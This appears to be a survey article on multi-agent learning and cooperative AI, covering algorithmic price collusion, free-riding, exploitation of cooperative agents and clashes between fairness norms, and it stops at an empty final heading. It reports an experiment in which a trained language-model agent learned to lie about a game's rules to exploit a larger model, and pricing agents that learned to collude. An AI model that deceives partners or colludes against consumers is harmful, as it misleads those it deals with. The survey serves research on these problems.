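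Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested whether collusion learned with one partner transfers to others. Their collusion index is 0 when the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. Agents that had trained together scored between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the firms' costs. They then stopped the learning and paired agents from different runs that had trained under identical conditions. The index fell to about 0 on average and stayed there however long the agents played. When the new rival had different costs from the old one, the average loss by Lanctot and colleagues' formula was 72%.

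In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the test with 1,024 trained pairs and an index based on prices instead of profits. The index fell from 0.669 for the original pairs to 0.134 for 2,000 random new pairings. Differences in the prices that pairs had settled on don't seem to explain the drop, because agents from different pairs that had settled on the same price did no better together (0.138).

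This happens because of how the agents respond to unusual prices. Each policy is a table with one entry for each of the 225 possible combinations of last prices. As training goes on, the agents experiment less and visit only a few of these combinations, so most entries reflect little or no experience. This rarely matters for a pair that trained together. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the two tables led back to the same price, or the same short cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. When one of these tables was paired with a table from another run, the same entries led elsewhere, and prices usually stayed near the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe collusion in this simulation as "a convention a pair keeps" rather than a strategy that either agent has.

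If agents come to depend on a partner's particular responses, hiding those responses should help their behaviour transfer to new partners. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained agents that saw only their own last price. These agents had to rely on simpler patterns that were less specific to one rival, and their collusion carried over to new rivals under some of the cost conditions tested.

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) reports a similar difference in an experiment with preregistered main tests. Some agents kept one partner throughout training, and others changed partners regularly. Keeping one partner raised average profits during training by 0.27 of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. The researchers then paired agents that had kept one partner with agents they had not trained with. Profits fell by 0.33 of the gap if the agents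 could see each other's prices, but by only 0.02 if they could not.

Adaptation to one partner may not explain this fall. Arslan and colleagues ran a further test with a simpler learner and rivals from entirely separate runs. Agents that had kept one partner lost 0.28 of the gap, and agents that had changed partners lost 0.18. That difference could easily be due to chance, so much of the loss may come from meeting any unfamiliar agent. Changing partners within a small group may also leave agents with conventions that only the group shares.

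All these tests used frozen policies. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents with new rivals and let them keep learning, the gain in profits fell from 85% of the possible maximum to about 20%, then partly recovered. According to *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), earlier studies found that collusion can return after roughly 40,000 rounds. That would take about four weeks if firms change prices every minute, and four and a half years if they change them every hour. The paper's own simulations suggest that collusion is much less likely if firms choose their strategies rationally and have different costs.

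It is unclear how far any of this applies to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. A neural network can represent similar prices in similar ways, so it might respond more sensibly to a rival it did not train against than a table of separate entries does.

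## Cooperation that was never tested by a selfish partner

The pricing programs had rarely encountered most price combinations, but this mattered only once they met a new rival. In a social dilemma, an agent is most likely to lack experience with a partner that defects.

### Why rare situations teach little

Most of the agents in this field learn by a policy-gradient method, which estimates how a small change in each action's probability would change the return. Write π(a|s) for the probability of taking action a in situation s. If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each situation, the gradient is

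∂V/∂π(a|s) = d(s) Q(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here V is the expected return, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after the agent takes action a in situation s. The factor d(s) is the share of the game that the agent spends in situation s, with later rounds counting for less. Qu and colleagues prove a version of this formula for games with several agents. Training changes the agent's response to a situation in proportion to how often that situation comes up, and doesn't change the response if the situation never comes up.

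Suppose an agent plays 128 ten-round games between updates and so responds to its partner's last move 1,152 times. If the partner defects in 1% of rounds, only about 12 of those responses follow a defection. As two agents learn to cooperate with each other, they defect less often, so each gets less practice responding to defection.

When a policy is stored as a table, an untrained response keeps its old value. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so learning to cooperate after its partner cooperates may also make it cooperate more after its partner defects, whether or not that increases its reward.

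The distribution mismatch coefficient is one way to measure such gaps. It is the largest ratio between how often any situation arises under one distribution and how often it arises under another. For example, 90% of rounds follow a defection when the partner always defects, compared with 0.9% when the partner defects in 1% of rounds, which gives a ratio of 100. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses the coefficient to describe how hard a learner's exploration problem is. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that it is finite only if the training distribution includes every situation that the other one does. It is therefore infinite if the training partner never defects. This theory covers a single learner in a fixed environment, so it doesn't limit the loss with a new partner, because a new partner also changes what each action leads to.

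Adding some defections to training is not enough to teach retaliation. If the partner defects at random and ignores what the agent does, the agent's best response is to defect all the time. If the partner plays tit-for-tat and sometimes defects by mistake, the agent does better in a long game by forgiving the mistake, because retaliation would start a series of alternating defections. Retaliation helps the agent only if the partner defects when it can gain by defecting and stops when it can't.

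### The response a model starts with

Language models already respond to defection before anyone trains them on a game. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured these responses in five small open models. Each model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against four fixed strategies, two extortionate and two generous. The paper compared how often the model cooperated after rounds in which both players had cooperated with how often it cooperated after rounds in which only the model had.

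A reciprocating player would cooperate much less after being exploited. The two models trained mainly to follow instructions cooperated 7 percentage points more on average, though Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 28 points more and Gemma 3 12B cooperated 14 points less. Three models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated 49 points less on average.

That drop may not be retaliation. Qwen3-8B, one of the three models, often calculated the expected payoff of a single round in its written reasoning and defected because defecting pays more whatever the partner does. Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score. With this reminder, the difference between Qwen's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones rose from 53 to 80 points. It did not help Llama.

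The default response to defection therefore depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. Jung and colleagues did not train the models further, so their results do not show how much of this default would remain after training with a cooperative partner.

### When self-play amounts to sharing rewards

Some forms of self-play produce partners that never defect. Suppose one network with weights θ plays both sides of a game, so that the first player's expected return is V₁(θ, θ). A change in θ changes both players, and the full gradient has a part for each:

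∇₁V₁ + ∇₂V₁.

The first part is the effect of the player's own behaviour on its return, and the second is the effect of its partner's behaviour. In a symmetric game, with both players using the same weights, the partner's behaviour affects the player's return exactly as the player's behaviour affects the partner's. This means that ∇₂V₁ = ∇₁V₂, and the full gradient equals

∇₁V₁ + ∇₁V₂ = ∇₁(V₁ + V₂).

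Aghajohari and colleagues prove that the self-play they used in Best Response Shaping moves an agent in the same direction as rewarding it with the sum of both players' returns. They also show that the gradient is zero in a symmetric zero-sum game, where the two returns always sum to zero.

In a social dilemma, ordinary self-play credits each copy's moves only with that copy's own return, which leaves out ∇₂V₁, the effect of the partner's behaviour on the first player's return. Take a single round in which cooperating lowers a player's own return by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If the players cooperate with probabilities x and y, the first player's return is 2y − x. Its own behaviour contributes −1 to the gradient and its partner's contributes +2. Ordinary self-play uses only the −1 and learns to defect, while the full gradient is +1 and leads to cooperation. Two programs that both train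 an agent against its own copies can therefore produce opposite behaviour because of this one term. In a game of pure coordination, the players' returns are identical, so both updates move the agent in the same direction.

In this example, the full gradient produces unconditional cooperation, since a single round leaves no chance to retaliate. Repeating the game does not change the incentive much. With the usual payoffs, each act of cooperation raises the players' joint total, so an agent rewarded for that total does better by cooperating in the round after a defection, whatever its partner does in that round. Early in training, when partners still defect, the agent learns to keep cooperating anyway. Later, defection stops, and the agent gets no further experience of responding to it.

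A selfish stranger can defect in every round against an agent trained with reward sharing and earn 5 instead of 3, so Aghajohari and colleagues consider reward sharing inadequate for teaching reciprocity. They combined self-play with training against the detective, which looks for profitable defections.

### Language models in three dilemmas

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, by Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, compares agents trained on their own rewards, agents trained on summed rewards, and agents trained to reciprocate. The researchers used three two-player games of ten rounds each:

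- The first is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves labelled A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it.
- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. They propose at the same time how much of each item to keep.
- In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange one message each before they propose, and both see the hands and proposals afterwards.

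If the players' requests add up to more than is available, each gets a share in proportion to its request. In Trust-and-Split, two players who both ask for all ten coins get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 per player per round. If the player with the winning hand takes all ten, the average is 50. Since the hands change from round to round, both players gain in the long run by telling the truth and letting whoever values the coins more take them.

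The researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in ordinary self-play, where each copy was credited only with its own return. All of them became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated somewhat at first but stopped during training. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly but still ask for all the coins.

For the remaining comparisons, Piche and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B with eight training runs per method. One group trained on the sum of both players' rewards. Another used Advantage Alignment, which favours helping a partner after the agent has done well and harming it after the agent has done badly. The table shows the average return per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent on the left.

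| Agent | With summed-reward agent | With greedy agent | With Advantage Alignment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Greedy | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

The summed-reward agents did almost perfectly with their own copies, but their return fell by 32.4 with greedy partners. Part of this loss was avoidable. With a greedy partner, an agent that always asked for all the coins would have earned 27.5, and one that strictly followed the cooperative rule, asking for everything with the winning hand and nothing with the losing one, would have earned 25. The summed-reward agents earned only 17.5, so they probably also asked for too little when they had the winning hand. They had trained only with cooperative partners, and the greedy agents' messages or past proposals may have led them to ask for less, but the researchers did not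 test this.

The table also shows that a selfish stranger has little reason to cooperate with a summed-reward agent. It can earn 50.6 by being greedy, slightly more than the 49.9 it would earn by cooperating. With an Advantage Alignment agent, a greedy partner earns 30.0, while the two more cooperative kinds of partner earn 37.1 and 41.6.

With a greedy partner, Advantage Alignment agents earned only 1.3 points a round less than the best possible response would have. They also took some advantage of the summed-reward agents, earning 44.9 while those agents earned 37.1. Results were similar in Split No-Comm, where Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 with each other, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. With a greedy partner, they earned 82.0 and the partner earned 86.5, while a program that always cooperated earned 68.3 and its greedy partner earned 141.7. In the prisoner's dilemma,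 Advantage Alignment agents lost the first round to a partner that always defected, and then defected too.

Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced robust cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rule is easy to state and follow. Cooperation was less robust in the other two games, even though the prompts explained what cooperating and defecting meant.

### Partners trained to exploit

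A greedy agent trained with copies of itself has not practised exploiting any particular partner. Piche and colleagues ran a harder test in the game Trust-and-Split, where they froze one player and trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent to earn as much as possible from it.

Their first target was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit it, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. One tactic was to lie about the rules. An agent holding scissors would claim that scissors beat rock, say that it therefore valued the coins more, and ask its partner to propose less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In the example the researchers examined, its written reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not whether the claim might be false. The smaller model also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, again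 at low effort, after about 150 steps, though this experiment was run only once.

The larger models had not trained on this game, so their responses to a dishonest partner came from their earlier training. With more reasoning, they might have caught a false statement about rock-paper-scissors. The experiment shows only that being larger did not protect them at this setting.

When the fixed player was an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner could not gain by exploiting it and learned to cooperate instead. This is stronger evidence of reciprocity than the returns with greedy agents, because those agents could not adapt to their partners. However, both agents started from Qwen2.5-7B. A different model might send messages that the Advantage Alignment agent had never seen and find a weakness that the Qwen learner missed.

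### Which parts of the training mattered

In half of the Advantage Alignment training games, the agent played with a copy of its current self, and in the other half it played with an earlier version. The researchers also changed how they estimated advantages, by running several games with the same random events, such as the same hands, and comparing each game's return with the average of the others. This removes differences due to luck, so the comparison reflects what the players did.

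They then removed one part at a time and trained three runs of each version. The table gives the average rewards.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.38 | 41.34 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.72 | 42.12 |
| Without comparison between matched games | 2.96 | 108.27 | 26.96 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.45 | 29.04 |

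Training with earlier versions of the agents as partners made a large difference only in Split No-Comm, where agents trained without them became greedy. Piche and colleagues think the older partners kept training varied enough to prevent a collapse into one recent policy. In Trust-and-Split, the agents did just as well without earlier versions.

Playing half of the games against earlier versions of the agent was not enough to produce cooperation, since every run without the Advantage Alignment term turned greedy. This would be expected if retaliation benefits an agent only by changing what its partner does later. Earlier versions are frozen, so punishment cannot teach them anything, and they may not respond to it within a game either.

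The Advantage Alignment term can also create its own Goodhart problem. It multiplies the agent's past advantages by its partner's current advantage, so the product is positive when both are negative. When the researchers gave the term too much weight, agents could raise it by doing badly themselves. They therefore chose the smallest weight that reliably prevented greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. A new game would probably need its own weight search.

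These averages are close to the scores agents got with copies of themselves, so they measure cooperation more than resistance to selfish partners. Agents trained without earlier versions scored 42.12 in Trust-and-Split, but they might still have been easier to exploit. Repeating the test with greedy partners for each version would settle this.

### How reliable the method was

Some runs also failed, which the averages don't show. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended up greedy. If those two scored 27.5 with their own copies, the other six must have averaged about 46 out of a possible 50, since the overall mean was 41.6. Two runs in Split No-Comm also stayed at the greedy level, and one in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable.

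In the failed runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its own outputs during play drifted from those used in training. The updates became unreliable, and the model increasingly failed to follow the required answer format. This looks more like a technical failure than a lesson about cooperation. A developer could discard such runs after testing them, but the test would need to include selfish partners as well as copies of the model.

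All the successful results come from the Qwen2.5 family. The researchers also tried Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, but all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. The researchers did not tune the settings for Olmo, so the method may still work with it.

### A separate policy for punishment

An agent can also learn a response to defection before any partner defects. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) have the agent learn two policies at once. The cooperative policy maximises the agent's own return plus an estimate of its partner's return, and the defecting policy maximises the agent's own return minus that estimate.

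The agent has no access to its partner's rewards, so it estimates them by applying its own value function to the partner's position, as though the two had swapped places. This requires both players to have the same available actions and similar incentives, but their exact payoffs can differ.

The agent uses a simple rule to switch between the policies. It keeps a running total of how much worse off its partner's moves have left it than cooperative moves would have. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. Morri and colleagues adapted this rule from Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018).

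In one test, the agent played with a partner trained by PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, to maximize only its own return. In a prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 4, an agent with only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 a round and its partner earned 3.7. These scores are consistent with the partner defecting in about three quarters of rounds while the agent always cooperated. When the agent also had a defecting policy and could switch between the two, the pair's joint return reached 5.99 out of 6, compared with only 2 for two PPO learners. The result was the same whether the agent's policies were fixed in advance or still learning.

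The partner kept training throughout, so it had time to learn that defection led to punishment. A partner with a fixed policy might keep defecting despite the punishment. The agent would then alternate between punishing it and offering to cooperate again, losing reward each time it offered.

Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, where two players collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, and each player can punish the other by temporarily disabling it. Two PPO learners had a joint return of 14, compared with 16 for a PPO learner and the switching agent, and 18 for a PPO learner and the purely cooperative agent. Each pairing had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so this order could be due to chance. But disabling a partner also stops it from cleaning, so punishment can leave both players worse off.

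### Relying on a partner that does the work

Agents can also depend too much on a partner that works hard. Qu and colleagues study tasks where the players share a reward but each is penalized for its own effort. In their simplest example, both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and each player that works loses 0.4. The table gives the return of the agent on the left.

| Agent | Partner works | Partner does nothing |
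|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing | 1 | 0 |

If one player always works, the other does best by doing nothing, and neither gains by changing alone. Training can easily settle into this pattern. The idle agent earns the highest possible return with its training partner but gets 0 with an idle agent from another run. It never trained with a partner who left the work undone, just as an agent trained with a cooperative partner never faced defection. Qu and colleagues measure free-riding by the difference between the two players' average costs, which is 0.4 here.

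Their remedy is strategic risk aversion, which means preparing for a partner that behaves somewhat worse than the current one. Instead of its ordinary expected return U(π, π₂) with partner π₂, the agent maximises

min over p of [U(π, p) + KL(p, π₂) / τ].

Here p is an imagined partner that tries to lower the agent's return. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the imagined partner's behaviour departs from the real one's. The number τ sets how risk-averse the agent is. When τ is close to zero, any departure is penalised so heavily that the agent considers only its actual partner. When τ is very large, the agent prepares for the worst partner possible.

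If the partner works 95% of the time, an idle agent expects 0.95 and a working one gets 0.6, so an ordinary learner stays idle. With τ at 10, the result is different. An imagined partner that never works would leave the idle agent with 0. The divergence between "never works" and "works 95% of the time" is the logarithm of 20, or about 3.0, and dividing it by τ gives a penalty of 0.30. Being idle is then worth about 0.30, while working is still worth 0.6. With τ at 1, being idle is worth about 0.92. Working becomes the better choice once τ exceeds about 4.7.

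If the partner worked with complete certainty, any departure would have an infinite penalty, and risk aversion would change nothing. The method avoids this by also rewarding each agent for keeping some randomness in its policy. Qu and colleagues prove that, with this reward, no equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game of this kind has free-riding greater than δ once τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and the amount of randomness. Guaranteeing half as much free-riding therefore takes four times the risk aversion.

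Preparing for a worse partner can also increase the return with the current one. In another of their examples, two robots push an object towards a target, and each robot's effort reduces its own return. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the force needed, and the object stops short. Moderate risk aversion leads each to supply 40%, which is best for both. With more risk aversion, they push harder than that, and their returns fall.

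### Results with an imagined worse partner

Finding the exact worst imagined partner at every update would take too much computation. Qu and colleagues instead train a second network, the adversary, to act as the partner. The adversary learns to lower the agent's return but is penalized for departing from the real partner's current policy. The agent trains with this adversary, so it regularly meets situations in which its partner has failed to help. The researchers call the method SRPO and compare it with independent PPO, in which each agent trains directly with its real partner. SRPO takes about twice as long to train.

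They tested independent PPO and SRPO in a small kitchen where two cooks carry onions to a pot. The cooks share the reward for deliveries, but each is penalized for its own movements and for collisions. In all 30 runs of independent PPO, one cook learned to avoid moving and left the work to the other. When cooks from different runs were paired, their performance depended on which roles they had learned, and two idle cooks delivered very little. With SRPO, both cooks contributed. They received more reward with their training partners than the PPO cooks did, and performed about the same with partners from other runs.

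The researchers also trained an agent with 30 frozen partners, taken from different stages of ten self-play runs. Even with this many partners, the agent learned to free-ride, apparently because all of them did enough of the work to allow it.

SRPO also helped in a game of tag with two chasers, although it slightly lowered their training return. In a simulated warehouse, the researchers trained teams of four robots and tested teams of ten. PPO robots collided more as the team grew, and SRPO robots made more deliveries. In a small version of Hanabi, SRPO agents still lost points with partners from other runs, but fewer than PPO agents did. SRPO prepares agents for a slightly worse partner, but that can't reveal which code a stranger uses for its hints.

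In the last experiment, language models debated school mathematics problems. Two models each answered a problem, saw both answers, and revised their own twice. Qu and colleagues trained four Qwen models separately and then paired them with each other, counting a problem as solved only if both final answers were correct. SRPO raised the accuracy of the 0.6B and 4B pair from 71.0% to 84.8%, and the other five pairings gained 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. When the Qwen models were paired with a small Llama model that had no debate training, their own accuracy rose by 1.7 to 8.5 points. When only one model was right at first, SRPO pairs more often ended with both right and less often with both wrong.

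Each language model had only one training run per method, so the differences may partly reflect luck in training. The kitchen result is more reliable because it comes from 30 runs, but the new partners in that test were trained with the same two methods.

The agents share a goal in all these tasks, so the results may not extend to deliberately selfish partners. In the game where one worker is enough, an agent that always works earns 0.6 with any partner, but a selfish stranger's best response is still to do nothing and earn 1. In a prisoner's dilemma, the cautious choice is to defect, so preparing for a worse partner could make an agent harder to exploit but also less willing to cooperate.

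## Partners who both cooperate but on different terms

Two agents can both be willing to cooperate and able to punish defection, and still fail to cooperate because they have learned different ideas of a fair outcome. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study what they call bargaining problems, which are games with several good equilibria where the players disagree about which is best. Choosing which side of the road to drive on isn't a bargaining problem, because drivers don't care which side everyone uses.

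### Total or equality

Suppose two players each choose X or Y. If both choose X, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Y, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, they get nothing. A pair trained to maximise the total settles on X, which gives 5 instead of 4, while a pair trained for equality settles on Y. The table gives the return per round within and across these pairs.

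| First player trained for | Second player trained for | First player's return | Second player's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Total | 4 | 1 |
| Equality | Equality | 2 | 2 |
| Total | Equality | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | Total | 0 | 0 |

Every agent loses its entire training return with the new partner. In the last row, the first player plays Y although X would give it a higher return, and the second plays X although Y would give it a higher return. The failure therefore doesn't require either agent to be selfish.

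Punishment can make the breakdown permanent. An agent that expects X may treat a choice of Y as defection, and its partner may treat X the same way. The first player's harshest punishment is to keep choosing X, which limits the second player to a payoff of 1 at most. The second player can limit the first to 2 by always choosing Y. If both do this, they get nothing in every round. Stastny and colleagues prove that in some repeated games, policies that are optimal under two different norms can end up punishing each other indefinitely.

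Agents can fail this way even when they know that partners vary. If half of all partners insist on X and half on Y, the first player expects a payoff of 2 from choosing X and 1 from choosing Y. The second player expects 0.5 from X and 1 from Y. Each does best by insisting on its own favourite, so two agents that reason this way both get nothing when paired.

Neither norm is clearly right, partly because both depend on the units of reward. If we doubled all the second player's payoffs, X would give (4, 2) and Y would give (2, 4), so they would tie on both total reward and equality. A third norm, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the two players' gains and does not depend on units. In the original game, following it means tossing a coin between X and Y, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. But this norm only helps if both agents use it.

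*Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes a related problem with agents that dislike unequal rewards. When one role offers higher rewards than another, these agents can penalise a partner that is cooperating fully. The paper proposes judging each agent's reward against the range possible in its role.

Disagreement is easier to avoid in symmetric games. If the two outcomes had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss that both players could see would give each 2.5 on average, and players following any impartial norm would choose it. Stastny and colleagues therefore concentrated on asymmetric games.

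### Agents trained under different norms

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA, which has no explicit norm, and with amTFT, an earlier version of the rule that Morri and colleagues used to switch between cooperation and punishment. In amTFT, the designer chooses what the cooperative policy maximises. Stastny and colleagues used either the total return or the total return minus a penalty for inequality.

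Two of the four games, the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are a repeated version of the X–Y game and a new Coin Game with two kinds of coin. In the new Coin Game, both players must step on a shared coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the other kind. Always taking the shared coins gives the highest total payoff, while under a norm of equality the player who gains less may take some coins alone.

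Scores ran from 0 for a complete breakdown to 1 for the best outcome under either norm. In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same norm and sharply when they had different ones. The table gives the amTFT scores in the new Coin Game, including those for agents that accept both norms.

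| First player's norm | With a total partner | With an equality partner | With a partner that accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different norms were very harmful in one arrangement (0.12) and harmless in the other (0.92). This is probably because the norms clash only when the player who gains less from the shared coins was trained for equality. That player then takes coins alone, and a partner trained to maximize the total punishes it. If that player was instead trained to maximize the total, it never takes the extra coins its partner would allow.

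In the X–Y game, amTFT did not classify a mismatch as defection, since the partner gained nothing from it. The agents failed anyway because they had no way to change norms. LOLA agents were not given a norm, but they also failed because some runs settled on X and others on Y.

The experiment shows what happens when agents have firmly learned different norms, but it doesn't measure how often training produces such agents. Stastny and colleagues discarded runs in which agents trained to maximize the total had learned Y instead. In the new Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned something close to the equality norm, so there was little disagreement to test. The amTFT agents also knew each other's rewards, which agents from different developers usually would not know.

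The agents that accept both norms are the paper's proposed remedy. Such an agent has a list of norms it accepts and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different norm on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed norms. In the X–Y game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no norm in common.

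### Agents that can predict each other

Agents might avoid these failures if they could see how their partners make decisions. Hutter (2020) tested this in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* with pairs of learners that played a single-round game many times, updating their policies after each round. Each agent could predict its partner's move and respond to the prediction. Each had to ignore its partner at least one time in a thousand so that the agents wouldn't predict each other's predictions forever.

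In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each agent a payoff of 30, and mutual defection gave each 10. After 1,000 updates, the agent with the higher payoff in each LOLA pair averaged 29.2 and the other 28.7. Naive learners defected, even when they started with policies close to conditional cooperation. Transparency made cooperation possible in a single round, but the agents also had to take each other's learning into account.

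Chicken was harder. Each player got 30 if both swerved and −30 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player got 0 and the other got 40. In pairs of naive learners, one learned to swerve and the other to go straight, so their average payoff was 20. Pairs of LOLA agents often learned to swerve together, but only when they assumed a moderate learning step for their partner. An agent that assumed a larger step than its partner assumed could commit to going straight and force the partner to swerve.

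In the worst case, when the agents assumed very large steps and used the simplified formula from the original LOLA paper, both went straight and got −30. Each agent predicted that the other would start swerving, so neither did. The method that Letcher and colleagues designed to prevent such overconfidence failed in the same way. The exact formula gave very different results, so the approximation partly caused the crashes. However, shapers also did badly in Lee and colleagues' 2026 Chicken tournament, where M-FOS, POLA and Shaper each averaged less than the naive learner.

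### Tests since 2025

Most newer tests use language models, which have already learned human ideas of fairness from text. In Battle of the Sexes, a standard game much like the X–Y game, each player prefers a different outcome but both want to match. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of language models that played it repeatedly mostly put matching ahead of their own preference. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) summarises a study by Akata and colleagues, which found that language models did poorly in the same game.

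Two different models can negotiate better together than either does with a copy of itself. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compared both kinds of pairing. When the players' goals conflicted most, GPT-5 Mini reached 68.2% joint efficiency with its own copy and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 63.7%, but the two together reached 79.8%. The advantage shrank as the players' goals became more compatible, and some mixed pairs then did worse than the stronger model with its copy. The paper also describes "perfunctory fairness", where models settle for an equal split that leaves value unclaimed. A shared norm can therefore also reduce joint efficiency if it doesn't suit the game.

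Models can also agree easily on bad terms, which an agreement rate alone would not show. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 trading tasks. Claude's deals were close to the best possible joint value in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4's in 14.5%, but only 8.5% and 8.1% were also reasonably fair.

Agreement was much rarer in *Sharing the Road* (2026), where language models bargained over road space on behalf of human-driven and automated vehicles. When both sides had aggressive objectives, they agreed in 35% of cases if one type of vehicle was more common, but in only 6.67% if the numbers were equal. Perhaps with equal numbers neither side had a better claim to the road and so neither had a reason to give way, even though an even split might have seemed obvious.

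A stated norm may also have less effect on a language model than a trained one has on a small network. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), an agent scored 5.17 on the utilitarian measure when aligned with utilitarian ethics, and 5.54 when aligned with a view that gives priority to the worse-off. An agent that follows its norm this loosely is unlikely to insist on it, so tests like this one provide little evidence about agents with firm norms.

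In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli gives further reasons for caution about such experiments: the classic games are in the models' training data, small changes in wording can change the result, and current models may cooperate because they are not very good at pursuing their own goals. The foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* adds that developers have a financial incentive to make agents more strategic and harder to exploit.

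### Flexibility invites higher demands

An agent that accepts several norms avoids most breakdowns, but its partner can take advantage of this. Suppose two agents play the X–Y game for ten rounds. A flexible agent picks X or Y at random and picks again after each mismatch, while an insistent agent always chooses its favourite. If at least one agent is flexible, the pair loses about one round on average before it coordinates. The table shows the approximate returns, listing the first player's return before the second's.

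| | Second player insists on Y | Second player is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First player insists on X | 0, 0 | 36, 9 |
| First player is flexible | 18, 18 | 27, 13.5 |

Each player does better by insisting when its partner is flexible and by being flexible when its partner insists, so the developers who choose these policies are themselves playing a game of Chicken.

Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off does not depend on their algorithm. Suppose a first player trained for X could earn more than 2 with a partner from an equality pair. The first player in that pair earns exactly 2, so it would gain by switching to the other policy, and the pair would not have been in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second player can earn at most 1 with a partner from a pair trained for the total. If neither side's policy can be exploited in this way, their payoffs together can therefore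 be at most (2, 1).

Newer simulations show the same incentive. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), two simulated players that stuck to their preferred outcomes in Battle of the Sexes earned nothing when paired with each other. Such players did better against agents that were still learning, because the learners gave way. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that in a trading game, agents based on GPT-4o made generous offers that other language models readily accepted. Statistical agents that bargained aggressively had many offers rejected but still earned the most.

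### Making unfair demands unprofitable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes that an agent accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal the agent considers fair. Suppose two agents get 8 each without a deal, and the first thinks (12, 12) is fair while the second thinks (11, 13) is. If the first agent accepted (11, 13), others would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. It can safely accept (10, 11), because the second agent then gets less than the 12 it would get under (12, 12). Both still do better than with no deal.

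A common variant is to refuse unfair offers at random, as a commenter on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes. If the first player insists on X, a second player that thinks Y is fair could accept X 45% of the time. The first player would then average 1.8, less than the 2 it could get from Y, and the second would average 0.45 instead of nothing.

These rules still waste some of the possible gains. *Cooperative Oracles* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation gives each player 1, but each thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each player wants 1.1 for itself and 0.8 for its partner, and reduces the partner's payoff by a further 0.1 for every point its own payoff falls short of 1.1, so both end up with about 0.77 instead of 1.

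A penalty also deters only partners that expect it. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) raises the problem that a partner may have committed to a high demand because it expected the other agent to give in. This is a serious difficulty for trained agents, since a held-out partner has had no chance to learn from the agent's refusals.

### Agreeing on what happens after a clash

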